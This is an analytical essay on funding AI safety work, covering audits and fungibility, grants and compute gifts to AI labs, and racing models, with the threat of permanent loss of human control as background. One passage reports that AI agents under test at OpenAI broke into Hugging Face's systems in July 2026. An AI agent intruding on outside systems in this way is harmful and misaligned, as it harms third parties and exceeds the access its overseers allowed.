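The size of the grant cancels out, because a larger grant raises both the temptation and the penalty. Suppose that the recipient can siphon off half of its grant and that δ is 0.9. The funder then needs these audit probabilities:

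| Value of an honestly used grant to the recipient (% of the grant) | If audits always find proof | If audits find proof half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 11% |
| 20 | 28% | 56% |
| 10 | 56% | impossible |
| 5 | impossible | impossible |

A small institute that would close without the grant is near the top of the table, so an occasional audit is enough. A large company that can pay for its own research is near the bottom. If it gains little from using the grants honestly, it loses little when they stop. If that gain is 5 percent of each grant, all its future grants are worth 45 percent of one year's grant to it, which is less than the half it can siphon off now. Even the certainty of being audited and caught would not deter it. The same is true of a recipient that expects another funder to replace the money or knows its grant will not be renewed.

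The funder could make honest use more rewarding by letting the recipient spend part of the grant as it likes. If this raised the grant's value to the recipient from 5 to 15 percent of its amount, an audit probability of 37 percent would be enough, provided that audits always find proof. Alternatively, a contract could let the funder reclaim siphoned money. An audit probability of 53 percent would then deter the recipient, because it would lose the half it siphoned as well as its future grants. Public exposure is a further penalty for a recipient that cares about its reputation.

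The funder must also be willing to carry out the threat, which is difficult when it cares about the work. Donors do sometimes withhold large sums. Bourguignon and Platteau mention that in December 2022 the European Union held back €6.3 billion from Hungary because of the risk that elites close to the government would divert it. Poland accepted the Union's conditions for its own share of the money, but Hungary did not, so even a large loss does not always change a recipient's behaviour.

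### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports the best experiment on whether audits reduce diversion. It covered 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The money came from a national programme financed by a World Bank loan, and a typical project cost about $8,900. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. Olken randomly chose some areas where every village learned, after receiving its funding but before building began, that the agency would certainly audit its project. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

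Olken needed a measure of diversion independent of the auditors and the villages' accounts. After construction, engineers dug ten holes at random places in each road to estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about their wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's true cost with what the village had reported. Some sand and gravel is always lost even in honest building, so the team built four short test roads to measure the loss. The estimated level of missing spending depends on these tests, but the comparison between villages with and without audits depends on them much less.

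Missing spending averaged 27.7 percent in villages without the promised audits and 19.2 percent in villages with them. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points. The estimates for the roads alone range from 4.8 to 8.5 points depending on the statistical method, and the smallest is not statistically significant. With culverts and other small structures included, the effect is about nine points and more certain. The threat of an audit seems to have reduced missing spending, since villages that had a first audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs.

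A funder can use these figures to estimate the most it should pay for such audits. If an audit cuts missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 percent, more money reaches the project as long as the audit costs less than about 10 percent of the grant, or roughly $930 for a typical road. Using the smallest estimate of the reduction, the limit is about 6 percent. Olken concluded from a fuller calculation in the working paper that the audits were worth their cost.

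Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts or improper tendering, which did not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. In the deterrence condition, p was 1, but q was low and the penalty was weak. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. Olken's estimates imply that missing spending fell to about 6 percent in those villages.

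Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, and the auditors did not examine hiring. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another, though officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. Similarly, a safety funder that audits an institute's equipment purchases could find more of its grant going to consultants who are friends of the director.

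Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In others, it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but missing spending fell only slightly on average, and the change was not statistically significant. The invitations did reduce missing wages, perhaps because workers had a personal reason to make sure they got paid. They had no effect on missing materials. Materials made up about three quarters of the cost, and no single villager had much reason to check them. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network that runs such experiments. When village officials distributed the forms, they could give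 them to their supporters.

A later analysis of the same data reaches a more favorable conclusion about the villagers. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), which has the same main title as Olken's paper, combined the villages that received invitations with those that also received comment forms, and separated villages with audits from those without.

| Missing spending (%) | No promised audit | Promised audit |
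|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2 | 20.1 |

Where there was no audit, invitations sent through schools reduced missing spending nearly as much as an audit did, but they did not reduce it further in villages that were audited. Gonzalez and colleagues find that people in audited villages attended and spoke less, and argue that villagers saw less point in taking part when auditors were coming. They also find no shift towards hiring relatives when villagers did the monitoring, and estimate that this was almost three times as cost-effective as audits. But the groups are small, and the researchers chose this comparison after the experiment ended. If they are right, a funder that pays for two kinds of checks should not add up their separate effects, because the second may do little once recipients and their staff know about the first.

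## Giving safety money to AI labs

A philanthropy or government can give AI safety money to universities, non-profits, public institutes or AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Much of the reasoning about aid applies to all four. The funder should compare what the next dollar achieves at each recipient, ask what the recipient would have spent without the grant, and expect the threat of losing future grants to work best on recipients that need the money. These results follow from arithmetic and from the assumption that recipients have their own aims, which is true of companies as well as ministries.

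The measurements are only analogies. Nobody can use the share of school grants that went missing in Uganda, or the effect of audits on Indonesian roads, to predict how much a lab would divert. The World Bank's exponents reflect one donor's judgement about poverty and governance, so a safety funder cannot use them to decide how much weight to give a lab's reliability.

Recipients also differ in how they spend diverted money. A university might spend it on another department and a non-profit on a nicer office, but a lab might well spend it on capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The calculations so far include no harm from diverted money, but a funder that believes faster AI progress adds to the danger has to include the harm from this spending.

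### When diverted money does harm

Let h be the harm done by each diverted million dollars, in the same units as the benefit of safety work. If the benefit of spending y million on safety is 2√y, a grant of x million is worth

2√(θx) − h(1 − θ)x.

The benefit grows more slowly as the grant gets larger, while the harm grows in proportion to it. One more million adds √(θ/x) to the benefit and h(1 − θ) to the harm. Setting these equal gives the largest worthwhile grant:

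x = θ/(h²(1 − θ)²).

If h is 0.25, then once $16 million has reached safety work, the harm done by a diverted dollar equals the good done by the next dollar spent on safety.

| Pass-through rate θ | Largest worthwhile grant ($ million) | Net value of that grant | Grant whose harm cancels its whole benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 4 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 320 | 16 | 1,280 |

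Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the ceiling by ten, and halving h multiplies it by four. Monitoring is worth more here than when diverted money is harmless, because each dollar it keeps from being diverted both adds to safety work and reduces capability research.

The best policy may leave money unspent. Consider a funder that has $90 million and can find only two labs, with pass-through rates of 0.2 and 0.5. It should give them $5 million and $32 million respectively and keep the other $53 million, for a net value of 5. Spending all $90 million would achieve at most about 3.5, and splitting it equally would achieve only 0.9. A foundation that has to pay out a fixed sum every year should look for other kinds of recipient before it raises its grants to labs.

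A funder also has to estimate h separately for each recipient. Suppose it divides $90 million between a university and a lab. The university diverts half of its grant to harmless research in other fields. The lab diverts only a fifth, but to capability research with an h of 0.25. If the funder ignored the harm from that research, it would give the university $35 million and the lab $55 million. If it counts the harm, the best split is about $53 million for the university and $37 million for the lab.

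### Why a leaky lab should rarely get more

When diverted money was harmless, a leaky recipient could deserve the larger grant. For example, the leaky institute (θ = 0.4) deserved more of the $90 million than the careful one (θ = 0.8) when the harm remaining from the danger each worked on was 1/y.

The next table repeats that example for recipients whose diverted money does harm. It measures the harm from each diverted dollar by the safety spending needed to offset it, at a recipient where $20 million already reaches the work.

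| Safety spending that makes up for one diverted dollar | Careful ($ million) | Leaky ($ million) | Unspent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 37 | 53 | 0 |
| $0.62 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| $1 | 49 | 41 | 0 |
| $2 | 35 | 29 | 26 |

Once it takes more than 62 cents of safety spending to offset a diverted dollar, the recipient that diverts money gets the smaller grant. Once it takes slightly more than a dollar, the funder starts to keep some of its money.

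The reversal does not happen for every pair of recipients in this example. The formula 1/y makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, so a recipient with a θ of 0.1 would get more than one with a θ of 0.8 however harmful diversion was. With a more realistic limit on the value of the first dollar, enough harm always rules out the leakier of two otherwise identical recipients first. A recipient that already spends b of its own money on safety should get a grant only if

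θ/(1 − θ) > h/v′(b),

where v′(b) is the value of the first dollar that the grant adds. With benefits of 2√y and an h of 0.25, a lab that already spends $100 million on safety has to pass on more than 71 percent of its grant. If it already spends $400 million, it has to pass on more than 83 percent.

Nobody has measured h, and people disagree about whether it is positive. A lab that can raise as much money as it wants may do the same capability research with or without the grant, in which case h is close to zero. A funder may also think that progress in AI does more good than harm. But a funder that believes this about most research can still worry about one lab's most dangerous projects. It should use the h of whatever that lab would do with an extra dollar.

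### Outside money compared with what the industry spends

In a conference talk, Manifund (2025), a platform for funding AI safety projects, estimated that the world spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and hundreds of millions on safety, a ratio between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. Safety funding has since grown quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the following figures for the main funders outside the labs.

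| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | 138 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

Many of these numbers are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation is an unusual outside funder because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

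More than half of the expected total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

Earmarking even these sums for safety would not force the labs to raise their total spending on it if they already spend more than that on safety themselves. Suppose the industry spends $300 billion a year and, without any grants, would put 1 percent of it, or $3 billion, into safety. If outside funders gave the labs their whole $1.85 billion, earmarked for safety and divided in proportion to the labs' budgets, the labs could withdraw nearly as much of their own money from safety.

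If money diverted from safety does harm, a small grant can do more harm than good. A lab that puts 1 percent of any extra money into safety spends 99 cents of each granted dollar on other things. If all 99 cents go to capability research, the grant does net good only if a dollar spent on that research does less than about a hundredth as much harm as a dollar spent on safety does good.

A grant large enough for the earmark to bind does not solve this, because the lab first moves its own safety budget into capability research. Suppose a lab has $50 billion and spends $500 million of it on safety, and that e million dollars of safety spending produces a benefit of 2√e. The earmark binds at $505 million. If a diverted dollar does a fifth as much harm as the next safety dollar does good, the grant has to exceed $605 million to do any net good. If the harm equals the good, the grant has to exceed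 $1.1 billion, roughly what the largest funder in the field expects to commit in 2026.

So a funder with less than that should not expect an earmark to control a large lab's safety spending. The funder can instead pay for work the lab would never do, require the lab to maintain its own spending, or give the money to someone else. If the recipient is a non-profit with no other income, an earmark constrains its spending from the first dollar.

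### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The best-known grant from a safety funder to an AI lab was unrestricted. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit that worked mostly on advancing AI technology, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support that OpenAI could spend as it chose, together with a role in running the organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

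Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best combined top researchers, advanced research and the explicit aim of building transformative AI. If such AI arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also wanted to understand the field better, have contact with leading researchers and give safety work more legitimacy. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

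Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the size of the grant partly because OpenAI had other significant funding. Other funding makes a recipient less dependent on one funder, but it also makes an earmark easier to get around. By giving general support, Open Philanthropy gave up an earmark that might have had little effect. In exchange, it got a board member who could see OpenAI's plans, question its leaders and vote. An audit of a safety grant would not have allowed any of these.

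The model needs one more term for such a grant. Let I be the value of the influence that comes with it, so the total is

I + 2√(θx) − h(1 − θ)x.

Suppose OpenAI had spent a tenth of the $30 million on safety and the rest on capability research with an h of 0.25. The money alone would have had a value of about −3.3. For the grant to do good, the influence would have had to be worth more than 3.3, which is the value of $2.7 million spent entirely on safety. These numbers are invented, but they show how the grant could be justified despite a low pass-through rate. A funder in this position should pay no more than it takes to get the seat, because a larger grant brings no more influence once the seat is secure.

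*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that Open Philanthropy's grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have gained something else. In Hoffman's view, this was an endorsement, since the grant made a leading safety funder a visible supporter of the lab. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. An endorsement can do harm even if the money does none, for example by helping a lab recruit people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, and the funder cannot limit that harm by auditing the lab's accounts.

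A commenter in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, rejects the idea that the grant bought the seat or brought OpenAI into existence. The commenter says that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, would have been happy for Karnofsky to join but did not need him to. If so, the money is less likely to have sped up capability research or given Open Philanthropy any leverage. The commenter also says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to show what difference any single board member makes.

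Karnofsky took up the role, and OpenAI listed him among its few board members about two years after its founding. He later said in an interview that the seat was a way to help with governance at a crucial early stage. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has done more harm than good by speeding up AI, and agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

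The grant is therefore a poor test of whether influence works as a substitute for control. Open Philanthropy rightly planned to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences at OpenAI, but answering that requires knowing what OpenAI would have done with a different board member. The people making that judgement also had close personal ties to people at OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but its assessment would still not be independent.

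Its successor, Coefficient Giving, has taken a different precaution with companies. According to Manifund, Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it and its main backer keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in. They donate the shares to a malaria charity so they have no financial interest in firms their policy grants might affect.

### What current programmes require

Many current programmes give safety money to researchers outside the big labs and attach detailed conditions to it. One of the largest government-led programmes is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million, and AI labs are among its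 donors. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tests whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its milestones, and reviews a final report against the agreed outcomes. Companies can apply, but on additional terms.

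AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) goes further into the money:

- Recipients can charge for staff only if a full audit trail supports the time they worked on the project.
- The grant cannot pay for lobbying, training or long-term capital equipment.
- Recipients may take money from other funders but have to declare it.
- If a recipient cannot finish the project, the funders may stop paying and ask for part of the money back.
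- An organisation that counts as an enterprise under UK subsidy law may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three fiscal years.

Payment in arrears is the strongest protection against siphoning. The recipient spends its own money first and then claims it back, so it would have to make a false claim to divert the funding to another programme. The funder can also stop paying after one bad month, so it risks much less than with an annual payment. However, a small organisation without savings may be unable to start work. AISI allows one advance payment in exceptional circumstances.

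None of this prevents fungibility, since an institute can keep perfect timesheets for a project it would have done anyway. The rule on declaring other funders shows AISI part of the recipient's budget, but not what the recipient would have spent without the grant. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000 to academic institutions and non-profits only, addresses this more directly. AISI's *Grants* asks applicants for research that would not otherwise happen, but an applicant knows much better than AISI whether it would have done the work anyway.

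The subsidy limit effectively caps grants to companies. It is meant to protect competition, not to limit harm from capability research, and it does not depend on the pass-through rate. Still, a funder who knows little about θ or h loses little by capping its grants to large labs at a few hundred thousand pounds, since grants of that size barely change those labs' safety spending.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic research, limits another possible loss, the share of a grant that a university takes for general overheads. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), a joint call for research on how AI systems interact, caps indirect costs at 10 percent in projects that Schmidt Sciences funds. A university with higher overheads has to find the rest elsewhere or relabel some of them as direct costs. The same call bans lobbying and offers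 up to $1 million per project. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* (2026) describes a larger Schmidt Sciences programme for projects lasting one to three years, with grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to $5 million or more in the other.

The labs have also pooled money themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in 2023. The fund's grantees include a university project on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

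Larger programmes do not always disclose more. By 1 November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the more than $130 million in grants it was finalising in June, and it had no application process for safety work. Without the list, other funders cannot tell whether their own grants add to the foundation's or replace them.

These programmes can also end quickly. AISI had planned another round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. A recipient that expects no second grant has less to lose by misusing the first, so the funder has to rely more on the conditions attached to payment.

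### Paying for what labs would do anyway

According to a 2026 argument, grants to recipients outside the labs can also displace the labs' own safety spending. Companies do safety work as long as it pays for itself, because customers and regulators dislike systems that misbehave. If a university solves a problem that a lab would have solved a few months later, the lab can use the published result and save its money. Total safety work then hardly rises, even if the university spends the grant honestly.

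Displacement can exceed the grant. Suppose a funder pays a university $1 million to build a safety test, and three labs would otherwise each have spent $1 million on their own version. The labs save $3 million between them, which they can spend on capability research. The person who made this argument considers the harm minor for now because the labs' safety budgets are small, but it is the same kind of harm that h measures.

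A second version of the argument is that safety work that reduces warning signs may replace effort that the warnings would have prompted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident made companies and governments more concerned about safety. According to the argument, if outside funding had prevented it, they would have stayed complacent and spent less on safety themselves.

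The argument has several weak points, some of which its author concedes. It matters who does the work, because a company under commercial pressure may aim for good scores on visible tests and hide deeper problems. Some labs may care about safety more than profit requires and spend the money they save on more safety work. The point about warnings fails once AI systems are powerful enough for the first serious failure to be a catastrophe. Before then, small incidents can still hurt people, and a funder that lets them happen to prompt a political response has to be very sure that the response will come and will help.

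A more basic reply is that labs may not respond to outside work at all. In a discussion of an earlier model of when philanthropists should spend on AI safety, a critic objected that anyone who controls only part of the safety budget must consider how the other spenders might react. One of the model's builders called this a fair point but guessed that the field's work changes labs' behaviour little, which would mean little displacement. Neither had measured how labs react, and nobody has estimated the pass-through rate on which the answer depends.

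Gavi seems to have displaced less spending on vaccines that few countries were already buying. By rough analogy, grants to labs are most likely to displace the labs' own spending on work that makes their products more reliable. Labs have less reason to pay for tests that might embarrass them, research that could take ten years, or methods of verifying a treaty that would restrict them.

Some funders already choose projects in this way. Coefficient Giving did so in its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, which closed in February 2026. It assumed that companies would reduce obvious factual errors without help, so it asked for work on subtler errors and biases that would not hurt their sales.

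The 2026 argument includes a recommendation to fund political advocacy, partly because companies will not pay for it. Companies might respond by spending more on their own lobbying, which would cancel some of the effect but at least cost them money. But many funders cannot follow this advice, since both the Alignment Project and the Schmidt Sciences call forbid lobbying.

### Telling safety work from capability work

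All these calculations depend on someone being able to recognise safety work when they see it. Grantmakers report that they sometimes cannot. One at the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, described an application full of fashionable terms and backed by several people in the field. The fund's staff read it closely and discussed it, but could not say how the work differed from ordinary capability research, and they rejected it. In another case, the fund had no expert on the topic and had to find a scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the supposedly new line of research was common.

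The difficulty can arise even when recipients are honest, because the same result can serve both safety and capabilities. One project in the Alignment Project's first round studies a training method whose outcome is easier to predict, which could help developers steer AI systems towards safer behaviour. According to AISI, the researchers will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, labs could use the change to build more powerful systems. The harm would then come from the success of the research, even though the researchers spent every pound as agreed and θ would be 100 percent by any audit.

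In its call on forecasting and reasoning, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that such projects might speed up AI capabilities, for example by producing useful training data. It judged the benefits more likely to outweigh the harm, because the sums were modest and the tools could make AI systems more transparent and better at judging their own certainty. It also defined the scope to avoid rewarding work on systems that act independently or deceive people, and held for-profit applicants to a higher bar. These precautions are sensible, but they rest on the funder's judgement of h rather than a measurement of it.

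A funder that doubts what a project really is should give it less than one that leaks a known share. Let p be the chance that the whole project is capability research, and suppose that the recipient otherwise spends everything on safety. The expected value of the grant is 2(1 − p)√x − phx, and the largest worthwhile grant is

x = ((1 − p)/(ph))².

| Chance that it is capability research | Largest worthwhile grant if h = 0.25 ($ million) | Largest grant if the same share leaks for certain ($ million) |
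|---|---|---|
| 20% | 256 | 320 |
| 50% | 16 | 32 |
| 80% | 1 | 5 |

The difference comes from diminishing returns, as it did for a recipient whose θ was uncertain.

Having many funders makes these mistakes more likely, because an applicant needs to convince only one of them. Suppose a disguised capability project has a 20 percent chance of fooling any single funder. If it applies to five funders who judge independently, it has a 67 percent chance of fooling at least one. Funders also often keep their reasons for rejecting a project private, to protect confidential information or to avoid embarrassing the applicant. Staff at the Long-Term Future Fund spoke to donors who had backed projects because they were sure the fund would too. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

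Asking other funders whether they have rejected a project takes little effort, and some grantmakers now do it regularly. But it can also spread one funder's mistake to all the others, and some good projects that look odd at first could end up with no money at all. A funder should therefore also ask why the others rejected the project. Evidence that an applicant faked data is worth acting on, but if another funder merely could not understand the proposal, the new funder should find its own expert.

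## Giving compute to AI labs that compete

A funder can also give a lab compute, the computing power of the chips that train and run AI systems. It might offer time on a government supercomputer, pay part of the bill for rented machines, or hand over chips. A lab uses chips for almost everything it does, so it could divert the compute to capability research, the diversion a safety funder fears most. Compute still looks harder to divert than money, because a lab can't pay a lobbyist with it or move it to an offshore account, and whoever runs the machines can count the hours used.

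Compute is also fungible. In the registration statement it filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 50 percent of them for capability research, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety research. A funder gives it another 2,000 chips that it may use only for safety. If the lab wants to keep the same percentages, it uses all 2,000 for safety and moves 1,900 of its own chips from safety to other work. Capability research then gains 1,000 chips, customers gain 900 and safety gains 100. The restriction would make the lab use a larger share of its chips for safety than it wanted only if the gift exceeded about 5,300 chips.

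The difference between compute and money matters most when chips are scarce. According to the same filing, demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded its capacity, and the company buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts signed well before it uses the chips. Even a lab that can raise all the money it wants may therefore be short of chips. Donated chips let such a lab do more capability research immediately, so a gift of compute can do more harm than cash of the same market value.

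Giving compute is a better safeguard when the recipient has no chips of its own. If a small institute gets time on machines that the funder controls, the funder can see how much the institute uses and cut off access at any time. The gift may still free money that the institute would have spent on renting machines, but the institute has no large stock of its own chips to shift to other work.

### What outsiders can check

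In AI policy, verification means giving one party reliable evidence of what another has done. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things that verification might confirm, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a lab applied, and the size and speed of its computing resources. Some of these are much easier to check than others. The next table combines the research Gan reviews with some obvious ways to evade each check.

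| Question | Can an outsider check? | How a lab might get round the check |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute does the lab have? | Largely, since large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count | Use chips that the inspector does not know about |
| Did it carry out a large training run? | Yes, if the inspector can monitor the chips | Train on chips that nobody monitors |
| Is it training a model or running one for customers? | A cloud company can usually tell on its own machines | Have a customer generate training data and buy it back |
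| Is it doing safety or capability research? | Only with difficulty | Describe capability research as safety research |

The last question is the one that matters most for a safety grant, and even an honest lab may struggle to answer it.

A cloud company can see only what happens on its own machines. A lab with its own chips can do all its safety research in the cloud, where the funder can monitor it, and use its own chips for capability research. The cloud company's records, though accurate, would not show whether the lab was doing more safety research than before. The funder would need records for all the lab's compute, including records from before the gift.

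Labs may not have such records themselves. Gan reports that Anthropic plans its compute as a total, not by individual workload. The company has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but this figure comes from best-effort labels for a single week. Counting published papers instead could make a lab look far more focused on safety than it is, because labs publish little of the work that improves their leading models, as commenters on the forum post *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* point out.

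### Cheaper compute in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what happens when someone makes compute cheaper for labs that are racing one another. Each lab buys compute at a price r and decides how much to use for performance (Xₚ) and how much for safety (Xₛ). Its performance p and safety s are

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how good the lab is at safety and performance, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more compute. θ measures the trade-off between safety and performance. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the lab also does more safety work. If θ is negative, better performance makes a system safer.

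A lab's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of all the labs' performance. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each lab loses d. Let σ be the probability that no lab causes a disaster. Each lab then maximises

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ).

The labs choose at the same time and know one another's circumstances. Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab would gain by changing its own choice alone. Each lab has some reason to invest in safety, since it would lose the prize and d if it caused a disaster. But it ignores the harm its disaster would do to its rivals, and any compute it uses for safety is unavailable for winning.

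If the labs are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely when θ is below α/β and more likely when θ is above it. For example, we can solve the equations above for two invented labs with α = β = 0.5, d = 1 and θ = 2, starting from a price at which the chance of a disaster is 9.8 percent. If a funder halves the price, each lab buys 2.2 times as much compute for safety and about 1.7 times as much for performance. Safety's share of their compute rises from 43 to 50 percent, but the chance of a disaster rises to 10.8 percent because the more powerful systems are harder to make safe. If θ were 0.5 and the starting risk were the same, halving the price would lower the chance of a disaster to 8.8 percent, even though safety's share of compute would fall from 26 to 24 percent.

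A funder that judged the subsidy by the share of compute going to safety would get both cases wrong, counting the first as a success and the second as a failure. Even with perfect records of how labs use compute, it could not tell whether the risk had fallen without also knowing θ, which nobody has measured for the most advanced systems.

A fixed gift of compute works differently from a lower price. In this model, labs can buy as much compute as they want at the price r, so a lab that planned to buy 10,000 units and receives 2,000 for free buys only 8,000. Its safety and performance do not change. The gift affects them only if it is larger than the lab's planned purchase or if the lab cannot buy all the compute it wants.

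### Which lab to subsidise

Jensen and colleagues find that if a funder can subsidise one lab and not its rival, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured lab has little need to race and can use its subsidised compute for safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, since it may intensify the race while leaving the rival able to compete. A funder that can afford only a small subsidy should not justify it by the effects of a large one.

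Which lab to subsidise depends on whether every lab can cause a disaster or only the winner can. The next table shows when subsidising the lab in the left column is better than giving the same subsidy to its rival.

| Lab | If any lab can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| Better at turning compute into performance | When θ is high enough | When θ is above −1 |
| Believes safety is harder to achieve | Not reliably | When its rival thinks safety is much easier |
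| Believes a disaster would cost it more | Never when θ is low, and otherwise only in some cases | In some cases |

When one lab is better at performance, the choice of which lab to subsidise depends on θ. When θ is high, both labs are tempted to neglect safety. Subsidising the stronger lab is then the better choice, because a wider lead eases the pressure on it and lets it spend more on safety. When θ is low, both labs are willing to invest in safety anyway. Subsidising the weaker lab is then the better choice, because a wider lead for the stronger lab would push the weaker one to neglect safety. These results only compare subsidising one lab with subsidising the other. In one of the paper's examples, where the stronger lab is twice as good at performance and the subsidy halves the price it pays, subsidising neither lab is best if θ is very high.

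More surprisingly, subsidising the more cautious lab is not always the safer choice. Suppose one lab knows how hard safety is and the other thinks it is easier. If the second lab is wildly overconfident and only the winner can cause a disaster, the funder should subsidise the first. But if the second is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising it can be safer. Subsidising the less cautious lab can also be safer when the labs agree about the difficulty of safety but one fears a disaster more. If the cautious lab gets the subsidy, its reckless rival cuts safety to compete. If the reckless lab gets it, that lab has less need to cut safety, and the cautious one gives up little safety to keep up.

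Several of these results depend on the model's assumptions. The threshold α/β comes from assuming power laws for both performance and safety. Experiments support such a law for performance, but Jensen and colleagues say there is far less research on how safety improves with compute. The result for very large subsidies requires the prize to stay the same however powerful the winning system is. If a lab also values better performance for its own sake, it may keep racing after it has beaten its rivals. The advice on which lab to subsidise depends on the assumption about who can cause a disaster, as the table shows. A lab that values safety for its own sake would behave differently from the labs in the model, which value it only because a disaster would harm them.

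Jensen and colleagues also did not prove most of their claims. They solved the equations on a computer for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. They call the results robust observations, not strict mathematical ones. The model has a single round, and labs cannot enter or leave the race, so the model does not cover the effects of a subsidy that attracts a new competitor.

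### Whose compute should safety take?

Gan considers a regulator that can dictate how a lab divides its compute and asks where extra compute for safety should come from. It can come from capability research, which slows progress, or from customers, who then get less use of the lab's models. A funder that attaches conditions to a gift of compute faces the same question, since a condition that protects safety lets the lab decide which other use to cut.

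The model covers a period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. With no new rules, the lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers, and the period lasts 18 months. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At each moment the risk has two parts, one that builds up for as long as a model of a given capability exists and one that comes with each advance in capability. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S that reduces both:

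risk per month = (h + k·speed)·e^(−S),

where h and k depend on how capable the AI is.

Taking compute from customers leaves the pace of research unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also lengthens the time spent with each system and delays the benefits of finished AI. Halving the research share delays completion by only 4.1 months, partly because research speed rises with the square root of compute and partly because the lab's total compute doubles every six months.

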